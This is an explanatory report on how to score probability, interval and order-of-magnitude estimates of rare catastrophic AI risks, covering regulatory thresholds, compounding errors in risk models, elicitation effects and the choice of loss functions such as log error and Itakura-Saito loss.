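# Scoring Interval and Order-of-Magnitude Estimates of Rare Risks from AI

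## What is estimated, and why a factor of ten matters

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern events that have happened rarely or never. They might give, for example, the probability that someone uses an AI system in a given year to help build a biological weapon or to bring down a power grid, and how much harm would follow. Experts, forecasters and language models all produce such estimates. Scoring an estimate means comparing it with what turned out to be true and calculating a penalty for the error. This is difficult when the numbers are tiny and can be wrong by a factor of ten, or even a thousand.

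A factor of ten can change a decision. Older safety-critical industries use risk thresholds, levels of probability or expected harm above which an activity may not go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Suppose two teams assess the same plant, and one estimates the risk at 1 in 30,000 a year and the other at 1 in 3,000. The estimates differ by only 0.03 percentage points, but the lower one puts the plant in the middle zone, where the operator has to show that it has cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The higher one puts it over the limit, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers shutting the plant down, according to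 ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). ONR does not decide on the estimate alone, because it treats its numerical targets, apart from the legal limits on radiation doses, as guidance for inspectors.

Koessler and colleagues also sketch a case in which an AI company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase (again 1 in 10,000) in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

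### How errors multiply through a risk model

Analysts usually build a number like this from a risk model, which breaks the path from a cause to a harm into steps and includes an estimate for each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors for cyberattacks: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Their product is the expected damage per year. The chance of success often depends on several steps. The invented figures below split it in two, making five factors, and each estimate is a third of the true value.

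| Factor | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 100 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of then completing the attack | 5% | 15% |
| Damage per completed attack | $4 million | $12 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$4.86 billion** |

If an estimate multiplies five numbers that are each three times too low, the result is too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. A reviewer who checked the numbers one at a time might still accept them all, because none looks outlandish.

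An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the distance between two positive numbers in orders of magnitude is the difference between their base-10 logarithms. A factor of three is 0.48 orders of magnitude. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, so five errors of a factor of three that multiply together come to about 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 243.

Errors can also cancel. If each of the five estimates is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, and the errors are independent, the product is off by only a factor of three in 20 cases out of 32. It is off by a factor of 27 in ten cases and by a factor of 243 in two. The table therefore shows an unlikely extreme if the errors are independent.

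Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. The number of pairwise correlations to consider grows from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Errors in the parameters can also share a cause. AI can bring in novice attackers, speed up their attempts and raise the success rate at each step, so an analyst who underestimates the AI system will tend to set all of those factors too low.

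The same arithmetic affects safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of that evidence. The model provides probabilities and severities, and the safety case organises them into an argument for or against deployment. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If the argument depends on ten claims and its conclusion may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, an even split allows each claim at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false, and few claims about AI systems have evidence strong enough to show this.

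### What the rules require

Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law forces a developer to put a number on probability.

The EU code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix of percentage ranges and euro ranges. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the code does not define what those are. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to decide whether a risk is acceptable using tiers based on what the model can do, with risk estimates as an optional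 addition.

Two other clauses relate more directly to scoring. Signatories must apply a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments, and one example given is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which nobody can know without having scored earlier assessments. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and these forecasts can later be checked against what happens.

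California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The statute, as enacted in September 2025, leaves open whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, but they could do both without stating a probability. By August 2026, three US states had enacted statutes on safety frameworks, according to a count by the advocacy group ARI (2026), and Congress was considering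 its own measures.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, and use them as a stand-in for likelihood and severity. The wording tends to be qualitative. For example, one company framework covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sorts models into moderate, high and critical, according to how much "uplift" they give towards a catastrophe. By contrast, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating the tolerable risk as probability times severity per unit of time, for instance less than a given chance of a given sum in damage per year.

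Koessler and colleagues make a decent argument for the companies' practice. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They think risk thresholds should help to set the capability thresholds, and should play a larger part if the estimates improve. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security because, it says, attacks planned by an "intelligent adversary" cannot be estimated numerically in the way that many accidents can. Most scenarios of AI misuse involve such an adversary.

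That objection is serious, and Murray and colleagues only partly answer it. They argue that a prediction in words such as "significantly" is much harder to falsify than a numerical one. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, somebody can go back and find out what went wrong. This argument mainly supports numbers that people will later check.

### Three kinds of target

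What can be checked depends on what the forecaster stated. "Risk estimate" can mean any of three things.

An estimate can be a single number, such as $20 million of damage a year. Scorers measure its distance from the true value once that value is known. Whoever requests the estimate has to specify which number they want, such as the mean or the median, because under wide uncertainty the mean of a forecaster's beliefs can be many times the median.

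An estimate can be an interval for a quantity that someone will later measure, such as next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud or the date on which a company's model enters a higher risk tier. A score can then reflect both the interval's position and its width.

The estimate can also be the probability that an event will happen. One example, adapted from California's definition, is whether a frontier model will contribute within the next year to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. We can observe whether this happens but not how probable it was, so forecasts of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 both look fine after a year without such an incident.

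### The vocabulary of scoring

A *quantile* is the value below which a forecaster puts a stated share of probability. If a commuter thinks there is a 5% chance that the trip to work takes less than 25 minutes, then 25 minutes is the commuter's 5% quantile. The 50% quantile is called the median. If the commuter's median is 35 minutes, the commuter thinks the trip is as likely to take longer than that as it is to take less.

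A *90% interval* runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. If a commuter gives a 5% chance to a trip shorter than 25 minutes and a 5% chance to one longer than 60 minutes, the interval is 25 to 60 minutes.

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the commuter writes down a 90% interval for the trip time every morning for 100 days, and the actual time falls inside it on 72 of them. Coverage is then 72%. Intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability, as these were, are called overconfident.

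*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of them. A forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value.

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Some authors award points instead, but this report treats lower scores as better, following *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation of the scoringrules software library. One simple rule for rain squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 70% then gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

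A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. The squared difference between forecast and outcome is proper. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Without the squaring, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. This matters for anyone with a reason to misstate an estimate, such as a developer whose estimate is near an approval threshold. A proper rule removes only the distortion that scoring itself would add, so a developer that gains more from approval than it loses in penalties can still benefit from reporting too low a risk.

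Two hypothetical forecasters, Narrow and Wide, estimate the yearly frequency of a rare AI-enabled disaster. Both have a median of 1 in 100,000, so a regulator who asked only for the median would not see how their estimates differ. Narrow's 90% interval runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, which is two orders of magnitude. Wide's runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, which is four. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, Narrow gives a 5% chance that the true frequency exceeds it. Wide gives a chance of about 20%, if Wide's beliefs form a bell curve on the log scale.

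Their intervals are for a frequency so low that it is very hard to measure. At 1 in 100,000 a year, a thousand similar systems would have to run for a century before the expected number of disasters reached one. Neither interval can be scored directly on any useful timescale, so Narrow and Wide have to be tested on other quantities whose values do become known.

### Why coverage alone is no score

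A forecaster who knows nothing can make exactly 90% of their 90% intervals contain the truth, so ranking forecasters by how close they come to 90% can put that person first. Asked for the heights of ten buildings, they can answer "between zero and a billion metres" nine times and "between one and two millimetres" once. Nine of the ten intervals will contain the true height. The same method works on any ten measurable quantities, with the ranges adjusted to suit them.

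An honest forecaster whose intervals each have a true 90% chance of containing the answer, independently of the others, gets exactly nine out of ten only 39% of the time. Otherwise the count is ten, or eight or fewer. Judged by closeness to 90%, the trickster never does worse than the honest forecaster and usually does better. Coverage is still worth knowing, since a rate of 50% is clear evidence of overconfidence, but a scoring rule that forecasters cannot game in this way has to penalize the width of an interval as well as a miss.

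## Deciding what to ask for: median, mean or upper limit

The number a forecaster should report has to be chosen before the forecast can be scored. Narrow and Wide have the same median, 1 in 100,000 a year, but different intervals. Whether a regulator should care about that difference depends on the decision it has to make.

### Expected harm depends on the mean

Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people. An analyst is 90% sure that its probability is 1 in a million a year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The analyst's median is 1 in a million. The mean, which is the overall probability of an accident next year, is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the median. Expected deaths are 0.1 a year, nearly all of them from the 1 in 1,000 case, which the analyst considers unlikely.

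When harm is proportional to probability, expected harm equals the size of the harm times the mean probability. Using the median instead can give a figure that is far too low. The mean is also the right probability to give for a yes-or-no question. For example, forecasters who are unsure how often a rare disaster happens should report their mean probability when asked whether one will happen next year.

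If those beliefs form a bell curve on the log scale, which statisticians call a lognormal distribution, a short formula links the mean to the median. Write the uncertain probability as m × e^(σZ). Here m is the median, Z is a standard normal variable (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1), and σ is the spread of the beliefs in natural logarithms. The mean is m times the average of e^(σZ). To get that average, multiply e^(σz) by the height of the bell curve at z, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and add up over all values of z. The combined exponent is

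σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2.

The last term describes the same bell curve moved to the right by σ, and the area under it is still 1. Only the factor e^(σ²/2) is left over, so

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The 95% quantile of Z is 1.645, so the top of a 90% interval is e^(1.645σ) times the median. For Narrow, the top is 10 times the median, so σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000. For Wide, the top is 100 times the median, so σ is 2.80 and the mean is 5.0 in 10,000. Doubling the interval's width in orders of magnitude raises the ratio of the mean to the median to its fourth power, from 2.7 to 50. Wide's curve gives a tiny chance to values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Excluding them lowers the mean by about a tenth, to 4.6 in 10,000.

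Both medians and Narrow's mean are below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Wide's mean is more than four times the limit. Wide gives only about a 20% chance that the true figure is above the limit, but some of the values in that 20% are large enough to pull the mean over it.

Severity can work the same way. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an analysis of deaths in war, attributes 98.8% of the expected yearly damage to conflicts that kill at least 0.01% of the world's population. It also fits several types of curve to the record, and the median yearly probability of extinction across the best-fitting ones is zero. The mean would be above zero if even one of those curves gave a probability above zero.

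### When errors cost more in one direction

A regulator may want a safety margin instead of an average. Suppose it decides how much protection to require from one reported probability. Overestimating the risk wastes money, and underestimating it leaves people exposed. Assume the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and that an underestimate is c times as bad as an overestimate of the same size.

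Raising the reported number slightly costs a little in every case where the truth is lower, and saves c times as much in every case where the truth is higher. It is worth doing as long as c times the probability that the truth is higher exceeds the probability that it is lower. The best report q is the point where the two are equal. If F(q) is the probability that the truth is at or below q, then F(q) = c × (1 − F(q)), and therefore

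F(q) = c/(1 + c).

With c = 1 the best report is the median, and with c = 19 it is the 95% quantile. Statisticians call this lopsided penalty the pinball loss. The table gives each forecaster's answers as yearly probabilities in units of 1 in 100,000, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 appears as 10.

| What the regulator asks for | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Median (c = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 75% quantile (c = 3) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
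| 90% quantile (c = 9) | 6.0 | 36 |
| 95% quantile (c = 19) | 10 | 100 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 46 |

Wide's report exceeds the limit once underestimation is about four times as bad as overestimation, but Narrow's does not reach it until the ratio is 19. A regulator therefore has to set this ratio before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise someone could choose the ratio that gives the answer they want.

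The mean falls at different quantiles in different distributions: the 76% quantile for Narrow and the 91% quantile for Wide. A regulator who asks everyone for a 90% upper limit as a cautious estimate will therefore get a number from Wide that is lower than Wide's mean.

Engineers face the same problem when they classify safety systems. The standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels, each covering a factor of ten in the probability of failure. One level covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per demand. If an engineer's median is 1 in 316, the middle of that range on a log scale, the formula above puts the mean at 1 in 100 when σ is 1.52. The engineer is still 78% sure that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100, which would qualify the system for this level or a better one.

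An upper limit with a stated confidence also constrains the mean only weakly. Someone who states only that they are 95% sure a probability is below 1 in 1,000 could be putting the other 5% on certain failure, and the mean could then be as high as 5.1%. Such a statement can guarantee a mean below 1 in 10,000 only if the remaining doubt is also below 1 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, allows engineers to adapt a case to a less demanding integrity level by weakening the claims, by accepting less or poorer evidence, or both. Weaker claims raise the limit and weaker evidence adds doubt, so a reader needs to know both the limit and the doubt.

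### The trouble with a mean that depends on the tail

One objection is that Wide's mean comes mostly from the part of the distribution that Wide knows least about. Wide gives a 5% chance to values above 1 in 1,000, and those values account for 86% of the mean. Few people could justify their 95% quantile for an unprecedented disaster over a number three times higher. The next table shows the effect of such a change for forecasters who all have a median of 1 in 100,000.

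| Width of the 90% interval | Mean yearly probability, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude (Narrow) | 2.7 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 9.1 |
| 4 orders of magnitude (Wide) | 46 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 190 |

Widening the interval from three orders of magnitude to four moves each end by a factor of about three, which raises the mean from just under the limit to well over it.

Averaging across experts is just as fragile. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In a group of 100 experts, a single answer of 1 in 10 keeps the mean at 1 in 1,000 or more, whatever the other 99 answer. Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of absolute probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that they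 would use probabilistic valuations mainly for less critical systems, partly because judgements of confidence in the evidence are so subjective.

All of this is true, but the median is still inadequate because it is stable only by leaving out the tail, which affects expected harm. If two forecasters give the same median but their means differ by a factor of 17, the regulator learns that the decision depends on how bad things could plausibly be. The sensible response is to ask for several quantiles, state the assumed shape of the curve, and report the mean along with how much it changes when the top of the interval changes.

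The tail is also the easiest part of the estimate to shrink with evidence. Suppose 100 comparable systems run for ten years without a disaster. That record would be almost impossible if the true frequency were 1 in 100 a year, but unremarkable if it were 1 in 100,000. Updating Wide's beliefs on these 1,000 system-years without a disaster cuts the mean from 46 to about 6 per 100,000, which is under the limit, but lowers the median only from 1 to about 0.7. This depends on the systems being comparable, though. AI systems and the people attacking them change quickly, so a quiet decade with old models may be weak evidence about new ones.

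Software engineers have studied how to use such records without overstating a system's reliability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) covers a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from whatever limited beliefs an assessor will commit to and finds the least favourable conclusion that fits both those beliefs and the test results. An assessor who finds the conclusion too pessimistic has to produce evidence that rules it out. The paper also cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about what to do when a system fails during testing and the developer fixes the fault. Keeping the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than restarting the count from zero. An AI company that patches a safeguard after an incident faces the same choice.

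### How the wording changes the answer

So far we have assumed that forecasters have definite beliefs and only need to know which summary to report. That assumption is generous when probabilities are very small. The best-known evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from experts and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

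Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It later surveyed people from the same sample again, after showing them ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction had fallen by a factor of 750,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

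The survey changed both the list of examples and the format of the answer, so it cannot show which change affected the answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, nobody should multiply their answers by a number of deaths.

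The percentages people give are still unreliable. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had professed optimism about AI and then put the chance of extinction at around 15%. People rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life. Random error also pushes the average up, because a careless answer near zero has much more room to be too high than too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises this problem, which Baron and colleagues call an end-of-scale effect.

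It is unclear how far experts share the problem. The public's first answer of 5% lay between the medians of the superforecasters (1%) and the experts (6%), and at the time of the interview the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second wording on either group. In the comments under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude would still be large. If the superforecasters' answers fell by only three, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

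In a series of small studies, Savadori (2025) again found a known bias in which a ratio written as "1 in X" seems more likely than the same ratio written with larger numbers, such as "10 in 10X". Participants also found the "1 in X" format easier to picture. If a format makes a risk feel larger, people may write down a smaller number to express the same feeling, which would be consistent with the fall in the public survey. But the studies used a seven-point scale, so their results can't be converted into a factor by which estimates would change.

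In another experiment, people judged an outcome less likely once they had seen the low probability of every route to it, which matters for risk models that break a disaster into pathways. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers substantially drove the effect. Karger's respondents who picked the lowest number on the list seem rather similar. Publishing the whole distribution of answers would help in both cases, because an average can hide a cluster of very low ones.

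The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun a larger experiment on low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger was not yet sure this would hold up. To measure accuracy, the researchers can use questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from various causes. Karger tried one in the interview with the host, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000. The answer is about 1 in 50,000, so one reference point cut the error from more than an order of magnitude to about 0.15 orders of magnitude. This is a single anecdote, and nobody has a comparison for extinction as good as lightning is for wasp stings.

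Advice on presenting risk estimates to readers is more settled, though not completely. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 3 in 100,000, for probabilities below 1%. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a weather study in which people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. Giving both formats, with one denominator throughout, takes little extra effort.

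### Quantiles, log scales and rounding

An analyst who wants a whole distribution can fix the values and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for values. Both methods appear in surveys about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, gave some respondents fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two approaches with 1,147 people over seven surveys. One question was about the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges, such as 80 to 85. In the quantile format, they gave the values that they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. People's accuracy was much more stable across surveys in the quantile format. The correlation between their scores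 in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58, against 0.26 for probabilities. Scores in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth, against 17% for probabilities.

This is good evidence that quantile questions are better at identifying skilled forecasters, but not that they produce more accurate forecasts, since each format had its own scoring rule. Some people also misunderstood the quantile questions and entered values that fell as the percentages rose, or that rose and then fell like a bell curve. Software can catch such answers when people enter them.

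Another advantage of quantile questions for rare risks is that the analyst doesn't have to choose any ranges. A list of ranges gives respondents a hint about the answer, as the list of examples did in the public survey. The analyst can even leave out the percentages. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) shows that several point predictions, collected together with penalties proportional to the error, partly reveal a person's distribution without any questions about probability.

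The scale on which people enter their forecasts matters too. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, the forecasting platform Metaculus used a log scale for some questions and an ordinary scale for others. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts by 442 people. Curves that looked reasonable on the log scale had very long upper tails when converted to case numbers. The lower ends were odd as well. A week before the deadline, the combined forecast for Canada gave a 10% chance to a total of 38 cases or fewer, when the country already had 260.

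The log-scale forecasts nevertheless tended to score better, because most people had underestimated the outbreak and the long tails happened to reach the true values. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that forecasters did not intend such wide intervals, but they could not test this because the platform had not assigned the scales at random. They call for a trial that uses the same questions on both scales. The choice of scale matters for risk estimates because someone who draws a symmetrical curve on a log scale implies a mean of exp(σ²/2) times the median, and may not realize it. A platform could display the implied mean and interval in ordinary numbers before accepting the forecast.

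Finally, forecasters and the people who edit their reports tend to round. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) measured how much rounding reduces accuracy, using 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and recalculated its Brier score, the squared penalty from the earlier rain example. With two categories, scores were 29% worse on average, and more than 500% worse for superforecasters. With three categories, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, scores were more than 10% worse. With seven, they were only 1 to 2% worse, although the seven verbal categories that US intelligence adopted in 2015 still made forecasts worse on 72% of the questions.

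The narrow categories at the ends of the 2015 scale, however, improved many forecasts, because rounding moved overconfident people's answers away from 0% and 100%. The study's questions were about elections and growth rates, typically answered a couple of months ahead, so it cannot show that anyone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

Verbal categories suit rare risks badly. The lowest category on the 2015 scale, "remote", covers 1% to 5%. If Narrow's and Wide's shared median of 1 in 100,000 is reported as "remote", a reader who takes the category's midpoint will get 3 in 100, which is 3,000 times too high. Rounding to the nearest power of ten causes a much smaller error, at most a factor of 3.2. Such errors can still multiply through a risk model, so it is better to keep one or two significant figures until the final result.

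## Scoring a single number by its ratio to the truth

Suppose a forecaster estimates that a chatbot will give dangerous instructions in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the company later measures a rate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate was ten times too low, but the difference is only 0.00009. If another forecaster estimates 1.1 in 100 for a risk whose true rate is 1 in 100, the estimate is only 10% too high, but the difference is 0.001, about 11 times as large. When a scorer averages such differences over many questions, the result depends mostly on the questions with the highest rates, and large relative errors on rare risks have little effect.

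Several other measures depend on the ratio of the estimate to the truth. In the table, q is the estimate, p is the true value, both are positive, and "abs" means absolute value.

| Measure | Formula | q ten times too high | q ten times too low | Report with the lowest expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | abs(q − p) | 9p | 0.9p | Median |
| Absolute percentage error | abs(q − p)/p | 9 (900%) | 0.9 (90%) | Median after weighting each value by 1/p |
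| Absolute log error | abs(log₁₀ q − log₁₀ p) | 1 | 1 | Median |
| Squared log error | (log₁₀ q − log₁₀ p)² | 1 | 1 | Geometric mean |
| Itakura–Saito loss | p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | Mean |

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averages about 1. A "statistician" knew the process behind the values and always reported the true mean for the day. An "optimist" always said 5 and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist won on both absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician lost on three of the four measures because those three reward a summary other than the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the measure in advance,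 or say which summary they want, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that rewards that summary.

### Percentage error rewards a number near zero

Percentage error is popular in business. In the three most recent surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. It does little harm when the forecast is close to the truth, because it then nearly equals the absolute log error (in natural logarithms), as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*.

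Percentage error is a terrible way to score estimates that may be off by a factor of ten or more. The error on an underestimate can never exceed 100%, while the error on an overestimate has no limit. Anyone who is very unsure can therefore limit their penalty by reporting a number close to zero.

How low they should go follows from a theorem of Gneiting's. Multiplying a penalty by a weight that depends on the true value has the same effect on the best report as multiplying the forecaster's beliefs by that weight. Percentage error is absolute error times 1/p, so the best report is the median of the beliefs after every value has received a weight of 1/p. A frequency of 1 in 10 million then counts 10,000 times as heavily as one of 1 in 1,000. For a bell curve on the log scale, the algebra that gave the mean in the previous section moves the curve the other way, and the best report is

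median × exp(−σ²).

Wide's σ is 2.80, so the median of 1 in 100,000 shrinks by a factor of about 2,500, to 4 in a billion. That is 1/25 of the lower end of Wide's 90% interval.

The next table gives Wide's expected penalties for three possible reports, with the lowest in each column in bold. The calculations include the tiny part of Wide's curve that lies above 1.

| Wide's report | Percentage error | Absolute log error | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
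|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a billion | **0.995** | 3.4 | 13 | 130,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (median) | 50 | **0.97** | **1.5** | 49 |
| 5 in 10,000 (mean) | 2,500 | 1.8 | 4.4 | **3.9** |

Even the best report scores barely better than a report of zero, whose penalty is always exactly 1. Percentage error is also a weak indicator of whether experts know how uncertain they are. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts and found that performance on percentage error was only weakly related to statistical accuracy, which measures how well the truths match the experts' stated quantiles.

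### Log errors reward the middle of the distribution

Absolute log error is the distance between the estimate and the truth in orders of magnitude. It is easy to explain, and it penalizes an estimate that is ten times too high as much as one that is ten times too low. The penalty is proportional to the distance in either direction, so the best report is the median, as with the pinball loss with c = 1.

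A forecaster minimizes expected squared log error by reporting the geometric mean of their beliefs, which is the mean of the logarithms converted back to an ordinary number. Wide's beliefs are symmetrical on the log scale, so the geometric mean and the median are both 1 in 100,000. The two differ for the analyst from the previous section, whose median was 1 in a million and whose geometric mean is 2 in a million. That is still far below the analyst's mean of 1 in 10,000.

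This is a problem if the estimate will be used to calculate expected harm, because that calculation needs the mean. Wide's expected log error nearly doubles if Wide reports the mean.

Insurers face a version of the same problem. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) predicted the final cost of workers' compensation claims, using data on about 82,000 claims. They fitted a linear model to the logarithms of the costs and converted its predictions back to money, which made them much too low on average. On a penalty equal to twice the Itakura–Saito loss, the model scored 11.8 on new claims, while a trivial model that predicted the same cost for every claim scored 5.0. Correcting the linear model's predictions for bias with a multiplying factor reduced its score to 3.8. The model contained useful information about which claims would be expensive,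 but fitting it on the log scale had made it estimate the geometric mean of the costs instead of the arithmetic mean.

### Itakura–Saito loss rewards the mean

Itakura–Saito loss, named after the authors of a 1968 paper on telephony, depends only on the ratio of p to q, just as the log errors do. To find the report it rewards, take the average of the formula over the forecaster's beliefs about p, writing E for that average:

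expected loss = E[p]/q + ln q − E[ln p] − 1.

Only the first two terms contain q. The slope of their sum is −E[p]/q² + 1/q, which is negative when q is below E[p], zero when q equals E[p] and positive when q is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the ordinary mean, q = E[p], whatever the shape of the distribution, so Wide should report 5 in 10,000.

Many penalties, including squared error, reward reporting the mean. Results that Gneiting collects imply that, among reasonably smooth penalties, only Itakura–Saito loss and its multiples do this and also stay the same when the estimate and the truth are multiplied by the same number.

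A tenfold underestimate has p/q = 10 and a penalty of 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.7. A tenfold overestimate has p/q = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.4. The gap grows with the size of the error, from 0.31 against 0.19 for a factor of two to 94 against 3.6 for a factor of 100. An honest forecaster still reports the mean, with no safety margin added. The asymmetry matters when a scorer compares forecasters who make mistakes, because those who overestimate receive smaller penalties than those who underestimate by the same factor.

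The heavy penalty for underestimates also makes average scores noisy. A single hundredfold underestimate adds as much loss as 67 tenfold overestimates. Suppose a forecaster answers many independent questions with beliefs like Wide's, cut off at 1, and always reports the mean. The average loss is 3.8, with a standard deviation of about 14. The scorer would need about 220 questions to reduce the standard error of the average to a quarter of the average itself. If the scorer used absolute log error and the same forecaster reported the median, nine questions would be enough.

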